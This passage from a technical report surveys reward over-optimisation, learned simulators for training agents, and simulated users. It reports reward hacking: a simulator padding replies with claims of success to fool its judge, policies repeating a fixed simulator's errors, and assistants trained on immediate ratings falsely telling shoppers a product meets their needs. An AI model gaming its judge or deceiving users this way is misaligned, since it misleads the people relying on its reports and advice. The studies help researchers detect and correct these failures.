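With p = 0.01 and 30,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4 and the largest possible gain is 3.6σ. With 3 million comparisons, they are 11.0 and 4.7σ. A hundred times as much data adds about 30% to the possible gain. It also justifies letting the policy move further, to a KL divergence of about 11 instead of about 6. Moving beyond that can't increase the possible gain and risks over-optimisation.

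Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so these results don't directly give the right limit for PPO.

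### Reward errors and dynamics errors

Neither study involves predicted transitions, whose errors can build up over a rollout. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse training in which learned models supply both the states and the rewards, as in Dreamer 4. Let ε_rew be the largest error in any predicted reward and ε_dyn the largest error in any predicted next state. In a deterministic environment, a policy's predicted and true returns differ by at most

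$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma m L_r}{1-\gamma m L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad m = 1 + L_\pi.$$

Here L_f, L_r and L_π limit how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to a small change in their inputs. The bound holds only if γmL_f is below 1, which ensures that small errors eventually die out.

With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = L_π = 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10 and the dynamics error by 180, because a wrong reward affects the score of a single step, while a wrong state also changes the actions, states and rewards that follow. The bound held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues tried, but it was typically about 65 times the actual difference, so it is more useful for understanding how errors spread than for predicting their size.

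In single-turn text the dynamics error is zero, so with one undiscounted reward the predicted and true scores differ by at most ε_rew. A test on held-out comparisons does not bound ε_rew, because it measures average accuracy on familiar answers and ε_rew is the worst error over all possible answers. Optimisation can move the policy away from familiar answers and towards those with the largest errors.

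Rewards may also be easier to learn than dynamics. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by a factor of about 9, but the squared dynamics error by a factor of only about 1.3. Part of the gap is probably because a state consists of many numbers and a reward is only one. However, small random networks defined both the rewards and the dynamics in this task, and people's opinions of an essay may be much harder to predict. Aouad and colleagues found slow gains, but this is compatible with the rapid fall in error here because they measured the best result after optimisation rather than the average error.

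As with verifiers, more rollouts average out random reward errors but not consistent ones. Timor and colleagues separate the two effects for REINFORCE. If b is the reward model's consistent error for each state and action, and B is the expected total of b over a rollout, then the expected squared error of a gradient averaged over n rollouts is

$$\frac{\text{variance for one rollout}}{n} + \|\nabla_\theta B\|^2.$$

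The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. If a reward model overrates long answers, a larger batch only makes the gradient towards long answers more precise.

### Remedies for both kinds of model

Researchers have responded to errors in learned dynamics and learned rewards in similar ways.

| Remedy | Learned dynamics | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Train several dynamics models and compare their predictions | Train several reward models and combine their scores |
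| Pessimism | Assume poor outcomes where data is scarce | Lower the score of answers unlike those that people compared |
| Staying near the data | Keep imagined rollouts short | Use a KL penalty or stop training early |
| Refreshing the model | Collect new interactions with the current policy | Collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers |

An ensemble of reward models can supply the uncertainty estimate that pessimism needs. Suppose five models score a strange answer 9, 3, 8, 2 and 3, and an ordinary one 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. The strange answer has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.5. If the trainer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the strange answer drops to 2.1 and the ordinary one only to 4.4. This method fails when the models share an error, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. Work that Lambert and Calandra cite found that ensembles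 reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it.

The theoretical case for pessimism is clearer. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover good answers well enough. But pessimism also makes the policy less likely to produce answers that are unfamiliar but better.

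The KL penalty is still the most common safeguard in RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

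Refreshing the reward model deals with the cause more directly, because people then judge the kind of answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing the total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, using one reward model throughout gives a gold score of 1.36. Replacing the reward model halfway raises the score to 2.30. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it must fail for large k because it would let the score grow without limit. Lambert and Calandra report that OpenAI retrained reward models on user data to make ChatGPT less evasive and less wordy.

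Sherry Yang proposes the same cycle for complete world models, with occasional real interactions to correct both the model and the policy. Updating a dynamics model takes much more work than updating a reward model, which only requires people to read answers the policy has already written. For a dynamics model, someone has to carry out the actions, including any four-hour training runs that the simulator was meant to avoid.

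## Learned simulators of tools and tasks

Collecting data for a simulator can still take less time and money than training in the real environment if real actions are slow or expensive enough. Sherry Yang argues this in a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Yang proposes that when an action takes hours or could do real damage, agents should train mostly in a world model and act in the real world only to test the policy and to collect data that corrects the model.

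### The argument from costly actions

An agent that runs machine-learning experiments may wait hours for the result of a single action. The rollout is very stale by the time it arrives, which harms the policy-gradient estimate. Slow actions also tend to be rare and to have large advantages, so the estimate is least reliable for the most important decisions.

Some quick actions are risky, because a half-trained agent with access to a live account could move money or do something else that nobody can undo.

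Yang considers three alternatives to a learned model. Imitating experts requires demonstrations, which are often harder to collect than records of what happened, and the resulting agents perform badly in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset requires pessimistic estimates for actions the data doesn't cover. Hand-written simulators leave out details of the real world, so a policy that works in one may fail outside it. A learned model could also predict how long each action will take, which would let an agent try quick experiments before committing to slow ones.

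Yang's February 2026 paper starts from the premise that agents have become superhuman where interaction takes few resources, as in games and competition mathematics, but not where it takes many. This was truer when the paper was written than at the end of the year. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who developed a simulator method called WMRL (World Model RL), write that agents already build machine-learning pipelines that outperform human experts.

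Choosing good experiments seems to be harder than running them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to propose changes to the training recipes of small language models, then tested the proposals in real training runs. The proposals helped on average, but 52.5% of those for ordinary left-to-right models made the model worse. Putting 300 past results in the prompt reduced this to 29.6%. There is still room for improvement, but the study doesn't show that agents are worse than people at this, because it had no human comparison and many human researchers' ideas fail too.

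The argument about running time doesn't depend on the premise, because an agent that already outperforms people could still improve with practice, and each practice run would still take hours.

### A simulator for seven kinds of environment

The Qwen team at Alibaba built the broadest of these simulators, which it describes in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The simulator is a language model that writes the environment's reply to each of the agent's actions. It covers terminals, software engineering, web search, tool servers, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For phones, websites and desktops, it predicts a text description of the screen rather than an image.

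Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions, nearly all of them in the first of three stages, continual pre-training, where the model learned to predict the recorded replies. In that stage it also trained on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine, because a simulated hospital system has to contain plausible medical facts. Many tool replies only repeat the request, so the engineers left most of that repetition out of the loss.

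The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples, which taught the model to reason about the effects of an action before writing the reply. The third was reinforcement learning with GSPO on about 92,000 examples. A language-model judge compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. These scores had a weight of 90% in the reward, and programs that checked some of the predictions supplied the rest. The simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding statements that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. The engineers responded by requiring exact matches for content with only one correct value, such as the contents of a file.

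The team's benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 test cases from real interactions between strong agents and their environments. A judge scores each predicted reply against the real one on the same five qualities, and the average becomes a score out of 100.

| Model | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, no simulator training | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
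| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no simulator training | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |

The training helped the smaller model more. The larger one scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, so broad knowledge already provides much of what simulation requires.

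### Invented facts and long episodes

Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities throughout the simulator's reinforcement learning, and search was the hardest domain for every model. A terminal's output often follows from the files and commands already in the transcript, but a search engine's results depend on millions of pages the simulator can't see, so it has to invent some results. The Qwen team warns that an agent trained on invented results may later treat them as true.

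In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, Deshpande (2026) attributes part of the problem to writing from left to right. Suppose a delivery record lists the service, fee, depot and arrival date in that order, and only the date is known. An ordinary language model has to write the service and fee before it has chosen a depot that fits the date. If it invents the wrong fee, everything it writes afterwards has to fit that error. A masked diffusion model starts with all the unknown fields blank and can fill them in any order, so it can choose the depot first.

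In Deshpande's tests, diffusion models with 8 billion parameters produced replies closer to the real ones than fine-tuned left-to-right models with up to 35 billion. Small agents that trained on the diffusion models' simulated rollouts improved by up to 47 percentage points in three unfamiliar environments. That gain is relative to the untrained agents, so it doesn't show how simulated training compares with real training.

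Errors can also build up over an episode, as with any learned dynamics model. If a simulator fails to account for a file the agent deleted, every later command that uses the file may get the wrong reply. AgentWorldBench doesn't measure this buildup because it tests one reply at a time and supplies the real history up to that point. During agent training, however, the history consists of the simulator's own earlier replies.

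### Whether simulated training beat real training

The Qwen team then trained agents inside the simulator and tested them on real tasks. All the agents in the table have 35 billion parameters. Claw-Eval covers everyday digital work, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark test the use of software tools, and WideSearch requires agents to fill in tables with information from the web. "Instructed" means the simulator also received directions for each task, such as when to return an error or hold back part of an answer.

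| Test | Simulator | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Claw-Eval | Qwen-AgentWorld | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Tool Decathlon | Qwen-AgentWorld | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | Qwen-AgentWorld, instructed | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | Qwen-AgentWorld | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| MCPMark | Qwen-AgentWorld, instructed | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch | Qwen-AgentWorld, instructed | 34.0 | 50.3 |

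Training for the tool tasks achieved little without instructions. The team attributes this to the simulator having too little information about the environment to reply faithfully. The instructions supplied some of the missing facts, such as the final state required for success, but they also made the tasks harder by adding errors and incomplete results. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

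For search, the team invented fictional worlds to avoid generating false facts about the real one. Each world had a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029, and the simulator generated search results and web pages consistent with it. An agent could not answer from memory, so it had to search.

The claim that simulated training beat real training comes from this setting. Over the first 60 updates, the agent trained in the invented worlds reached 50.3 on WideSearch, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. Both learned to make fewer searches, but the number of full pages opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0 for the agent in the invented worlds and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the live-search agent. The simulator had instructions to leave complete answers out of its search summaries, so agents had to open the pages. The live engine's summaries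 often contained enough information to answer without opening a page.

The simulated search engine in this comparison was therefore also more demanding than the live one, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A simple program could have shortened the live engine's summaries, much as the software layer in *EnvHarness* cuts down an agent's observations. Without a test against that modified live engine, the result shows that simulated training can teach useful search habits, but not that simulation itself was the advantage.

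The Qwen team values the simulator for creating conditions that are rare in real systems and for imitating software that developers can't safely run or obtain. It says its aim is not to reduce costs. This argument differs from Sherry Yang's and could apply even where the real environment takes almost no compute.

### Predicting the results of experiments

WMRL tests the argument from cost more directly. Its agents write programs for Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build models that make predictions from a dataset. Normally, each program has to train a model before it can be scored. In WMRL, a language model reads most of the programs and predicts their outcomes instead.

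If r(τ) is the real score of rollout τ, the predicted score is

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau),$$

where b is a consistent error, or bias, and ξ is random noise. Training on predictions alone maximises the average of r̂ in place of the average of r. Yang and colleagues call this the surrogate objective.

If a simulator overrates every program in a group by the same amount, the update is unaffected, because subtracting the group mean removes the bias. Suppose two programs have real scores of 0.4 and 0.6. If the simulator overrates both by 0.1, their advantages are still −0.1 and +0.1. If it overrates only the first, by 0.3, the predicted scores become 0.7 and 0.6, and the update favours the worse program.

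The effect on the final policy has an upper limit. If J* is the best possible average score and J(θ_T) is the policy's average score after T updates, then

$$J^{*} - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2).$$

B is the largest bias, σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise, and ε(T) is the term that shrinks as training continues. Smaller update steps reduce the noise term, but neither smaller steps nor longer training reduces the bias term. The proof assumes that any policy where the gradient is zero is optimal, which may not be true for a language model.

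To correct the simulator, WMRL really runs the programs in about 10% of the groups. It uses the results in two ways:

- **Debiasing.** WMRL fits a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones and refits it as new results arrive. The curve can never fall, so a higher prediction can't become a lower corrected score. If programs predicted at 0.6 and 0.8 really score 0.7 and 0.3, a curve fitted to those two results gives both 0.5. It can therefore cancel a wrong preference but can't reverse it.
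- **Denoising.** Groups with real scores get more weight, and the weight rises when the corrected predictions become less accurate. At the end of a warm-up period the weight is 2, so the real 10% of groups supply about 18% of the total weight. If the squared prediction error then triples, the weight rises to 4 and the share to 31%.

Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The simulator was a frozen copy of the agent's starting model, so the agent could not learn from a stronger model. Scores are the average percentage of a competition's entrants that the agent beat, on tasks from two benchmarks that it had not seen in training.

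| Training | GPU-hours, 4B | MLE-Dojo, 4B | DSBench, 4B | GPU-hours, 9B | MLE-Dojo, 9B | DSBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 | 17.1 | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulator only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training with the uncorrected simulator produced 56% to 71% of the gain from real training with less than a third of the compute. Mixing in real results without the two corrections was still worse than training on real runs alone. With both corrections, WMRL scored higher than real training and used 3.1 to 3.4 times less compute.

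The theory explains why WMRL could match real training, but not why it scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher. The reported scores average eight attempts per task and don't show how much results vary between training runs, so chance may explain part of the lead. The compute saving is much larger and more convincing.

WMRL also raised a robot policy's success rate on a simulated kitchen-style benchmark from 38.3% with ordinary rewards to 41.2%. But here the learned model only evaluated images from rollouts the robot had already carried out, so the experiment didn't test predicted dynamics.

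### How a policy exploits a fixed simulator

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, deals with even more expensive experiments. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes a change to another language model's architecture or training. Fully testing one proposal on a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours. Testing 25,600 proposals, enough for a modest reinforcement-learning run, would take more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

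The simulator is GPT-6-sol with the results of real experiments in its prompt. It predicts how much each proposal will improve the model, and this prediction, scaled to be comparable across tasks, is the main part of the reward. The simulator starts with 100 records. At three points in training, Lin and colleagues run some of the agent's current proposals that the simulator rates highest and add the results to the prompt. Over 96 updates, the simulator scored more than 24,000 proposals using the results of about 200 real experiments. The total cost, including training, was $56,100.

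LM2LM trained a smaller model to make better proposals than GPT-6-sol, which supplied its rewards. The final agent's proposals reduced the prediction error of left-to-right models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. GPT-6-sol's proposals reduced it by an average of 0.0065, and seeing 300 real results did not improve this. On a family of models left out of training, the agent's average reduction was 0.054, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6-sol with those results.

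Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose simulator kept its original 100 records. They ran proposals from different stages of training and measured the cosine similarity between the real and predicted advantages, which is negative when the two tend to point in opposite directions. With fixed records, the similarity fell from 0.69 after 16 updates to −0.42 after 128. By then the simulator picked the better of two proposals only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. With updated records, the similarity stayed between 0.50 and 0.71.

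For example, the simulator overrated a change to the optimiser of NanoChat, a small open-source language model. On the scaled reward, it predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25, but the real result was −1.46. By the 64th update, the agent trained with fixed records was proposing this change in 79% of its NanoChat attempts, up from 30%. In LM2LM, the first round of real tests revealed the error, and the share fell to 8%.

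Running real experiments on the highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 0.017, compared with 0.011 for randomly chosen current proposals. A fixed set of 200 records gave 0.015, so most of the benefit at 96 updates did not depend on refreshing the records. Refreshing seems to matter more as training continues, because the policy has more time to find and repeat the simulator's errors.

In both WMRL and LM2LM, the reward comes from a single prediction about a finished proposal or program. The simulators therefore closely resemble reward models and avoid the drift of a simulated conversation. Both support Sherry Yang's proposal for experiments whose results a model can predict from the code or a description, but they provide less evidence about tasks where an agent must respond to a long series of predicted events.

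### Prediction as training for the agent

An agent can also learn to predict its environment without practising in a simulated one. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML, 2026) uses this as a training stage before ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent first acts in the real environment, and GRPO then trains it to predict the environment's reply to each action. A separate network converts the predicted and real replies into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. A prediction can therefore earn the reward with different wording if its meaning is right.

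This stage raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. Supervised training on the exact wording of the same replies lowered it to 2.8%. The Qwen team also trained an agent to predict replies, and the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. In one task, the model before training wrongly predicted that a mail server chooses a delivery route before checking that the recipient exists. After training, it predicted the correct order and changed the right setting.

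Other methods add prediction to the reinforcement learning itself. A rollout in a terminal already contains the output of every command, but GRPO normally trains only on the tokens the agent wrote. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, also train the agent to predict the terminal's output:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{output}}.$$

The second term is the usual next-token prediction loss on the output. It needs no extra rollouts, and it gives the agent something to learn from even when every attempt in a group fails. The weight λ has to be small. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well, but at 0.2 training could collapse, leaving an agent whose commands produced predictable but useless output.

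Some output, such as a random identification number, is impossible to predict, and the usual loss produces the largest gradients for those tokens. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) introduces PaW, which instead uses the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the correct token. When p = 0.01, this reduces the gradient on that token's score from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also gives prediction less weight on tasks where the agent already earns high rewards.

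| Method | Agent | Test | Task reward only | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWML, then GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 81.0 | 87.9 |
| RWML, then GRPO | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench, customer service | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| ECHO | Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| ECHO | Qwen3-14B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| ECHO | Qwen3-8B, after expert demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
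| PaW with GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| PaW with GiGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 90.8 | 91.8 |

ECHO doubled scores from a very low base. With it, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 48 of 445 attempts instead of 23. When the model had already been trained on expert demonstrations, ECHO added only one success. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach much of the same familiarity with terminals, along with strategies that prediction alone doesn't teach.

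Training an ECHO-trained agent further on prediction alone, with no verifier, raised its success rate by up to 10 percentage points on tasks that involved writing Python scripts, but lowered it by 3.9 points on a more varied set. Predicting an error message seems to help most when the message points directly to the next step.

### Computers built from code

A language model can also write an environment as a program instead of predicting the environment's replies. *Agent World Model* (2026) did this for agents that use tools. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole personal computers, with websites, local files and online services, in a version called WildAWM.

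A coding agent invents a person, plans that person's activities day by day, and writes programs that create the matching files and database records. The researchers keep each day's version of the computer only if running the programs twice gives the same result. These computers store their current state, so a file stays deleted after an agent deletes it, whereas a language model acting as the simulator has to infer the state from a transcript.

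Each of the 341 tasks requires a graphical interface, a command line and calls to online services. Before accepting a task, Wang and colleagues have several agents make six attempts at it, three with hints. The test program, a language-model judge and an agent that inspects the computer must agree on the outcome of every attempt. The researchers also give the judges false information about the outcome to see whether their verdicts change. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of the tasks, but this figure is a poor guide to its performance in ordinary computer use because the researchers chose tasks for their difficulty.

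Two Qwen models trained only on these computers improved on all eight outside benchmarks. WildAWM therefore needs no learned simulator to avoid the danger of practising in live accounts. The training is model-free in this report's terms because the agent acts in a real program, even though a language model wrote that program. The approach doesn't help when the expensive part is a real experiment, since code can recreate an online shop but not the unknown result of a four-hour training run.

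### The policy gradient inside a simulator

Most of these systems change where the experience or the training signal comes from and keep a familiar update rule for the agent.

| System | Role of the simulator or prediction | How the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande's diffusion models | Replace the environment's replies | GRPO |
| WMRL | Replaces most experimental results | GRPO, without division by the standard deviation |
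| LM2LM | Replaces most experimental results | DAPO, without division by the standard deviation |
| RWML | Adds a stage before training on task rewards | GRPO in both stages |
| ECHO | Adds a loss on terminal output | GRPO |
| PaW | Adds a loss on the environment's replies | GRPO or GiGPO |

The Qwen team trained its simulator with GSPO and describes the agents' training as multi-turn reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as online reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues state that WMRL's corrections act mainly on the rewards and that the choice of update rule is separate.

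None of the six systems in the table derives the agent's policy from Q-values, and none searches through simulated futures before acting, as EfficientZero V2 does. WMRL and LM2LM are model-based in that their rewards come from a learned simulator, but they still use policy gradients. A good simulator may even strengthen the case for critic-free methods. A critic helped most when large batches of rollouts were impractical, and LM2LM could score 2,048 proposals at a time because almost none of them required a real experiment.

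## Simulated users in training

A language model can rebuild an online shop as a program, but nobody can write a program that replies exactly as a particular customer would. GRPO also needs several conversations that start from the same point, and a trainer can't reset a person. Suppose each update uses 64 requests with eight conversations each, and the user writes five messages per conversation. People would have to write 2,560 messages for every update, which would take about 43 hours of work at one minute per message.

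Developers often use a second language model to play the user. They give it a goal, such as getting a refund for a damaged lamp, and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient customer who writes short messages. The policy sees only the messages. The two models take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a limit. Then the result is scored, usually by a third language model that can see the user's goal or by a program that checks whether the task is done.

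*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) describes the user as the environment's transition function, because the user's reply determines the next state of the conversation. A simulated user is therefore a learned model of the environment, and training against one is model-based reinforcement learning.

### Scoring a message by where the conversation leads

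In the earlier example, a user wants help with a tax form but doesn't name a country. The policy can guess the country or ask, and its guess is right half the time. A judge that sees only the first message might score full instructions at 0.7 and a question at 0.3.

Now suppose the judge scores the whole conversation. It gives 1 if the user ends up with the right instructions and 0 otherwise, then subtracts 0.1 if the user had to answer a question and 0.2 if the user had to correct a wrong guess. If half of guesses are right and half the users given wrong instructions notice the mistake, guessing scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.7 on average. Asking scores 0.9, so training on this score makes questions more common, unlike training on the earlier score, which makes them rarer.

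The second score also discourages unnecessary questions. If the guess were right 95% of the time, guessing would score 0.97, compared with 0.9 for asking. But the scores depend on how often the simulated user notices mistakes. If the user noticed every mistake, guessing with the original accuracy would also score 0.9, and the policy would have no reason to ask.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each message in this way. If t is the conversation up to and including the message, and f is a simulated continuation, the message's reward is

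$$\text{MR} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t \cup f)\big].$$

R\* combines success on the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a length penalty. Simulating the conversation resembles VinePPO's sampling of continuations, but it requires the user's replies as well as the policy's. The simulation can stop after a few turns to save compute, and Wu and colleagues found that two turns gave a good balance.

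With GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on three tasks: editing a document towards a hidden original, writing programs and solving hard mathematics problems.

| Assistant | Similarity to original document (BLEU) | Programs passing tests, % | Mathematics accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| The same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
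| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

In one coding task, the simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for, and its final program was still wrong after corrections. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences, and its program passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the original model's first message higher, but the multi-turn reward was much higher for CollabLLM's question.

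The training also made the model ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate question-answering benchmark, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

CollabLLM's benefits carried over to human users. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document very good, compared with 39% of those who used the original model, and CollabLLM users spent 10.4% less time.

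### Rating an answer after its consequences

Even a score for the whole conversation can reward bad advice if the harm appears after the conversation ends. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale has that resolution. If the assistant falsely says that one does, the shopper may buy it and rate the assistant highly.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace the problem to the user's forecast. An immediate rating reflects the utility U that the user expects, and the assistant can change that expectation:

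$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U].$$

Here s is the true state of the world, such as the television's resolution, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and b is the user's belief about s given z. P_W is a world model's estimate, which doesn't depend on what the assistant said. In RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), a simulated user makes a decision and rates the assistant only after a world model reveals the outcome.

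Liang and colleagues used PPO and DPO to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. Llama-3.1-70B served as both the simulated user and the world model. When the user rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the user's true utility fell.

Two hundred people then tried shopping assistants based on Llama-3-8B. A participant's utility was −1 if they bought something that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price they paid.

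| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have missed the difference. However, the outcomes were unusually easy to simulate, because a table listed each product's features. Predicting the results of career or medical advice would be much harder.

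### How simulated users differ from people

Assistant models prompted to play customers are unusually easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the user's role on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service.

| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
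|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to give all the details at once, and they were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. More detailed prompting may not remove these differences. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

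A more realistic simulated user wouldn't correct a faulty reward. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Simulated users may also reverse how sycophancy (eagerness to agree and please) develops in a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that in conversations with people, the model was more sycophantic than the user, and each side's sycophancy encouraged the other's. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the model, which became less so in response. A policy trained with simulated users would therefore get little practice at resisting the mutual sycophancy that builds up with people.

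The choice of simulator can change an agent's score substantially. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They also recruited people for 18 of these tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five. Five attempts give a rough estimate of difficulty, so chance probably explains part of these gaps. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent trained with such a simulator could therefore work less well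 for some groups than for others.

### Models trained to imitate users

Developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and agreeable, so a better assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model learned to predict the user's messages, given a summary of the user's goal.

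A GPT-4o assistant's score on mathematics and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user. Naous and colleagues attribute the fall to UserLM-8b's more realistic behaviour, but some of it may be because UserLM-8b left out more of the necessary information. It conveyed about 76% of it, compared with 85% for GPT-4o.

Imitation models often have trouble following a detailed goal. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tests, UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the service agent, and all four specialised simulators resembled people less than the best general models did.

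Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to combine realism with accuracy. They first trained a model to imitate users, then improved it using GRPO with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator's messages convey. The termination score rewards the simulator for ending the conversation only after conveying them all. The quality score is zero if the simulator repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant. The naturalness score comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

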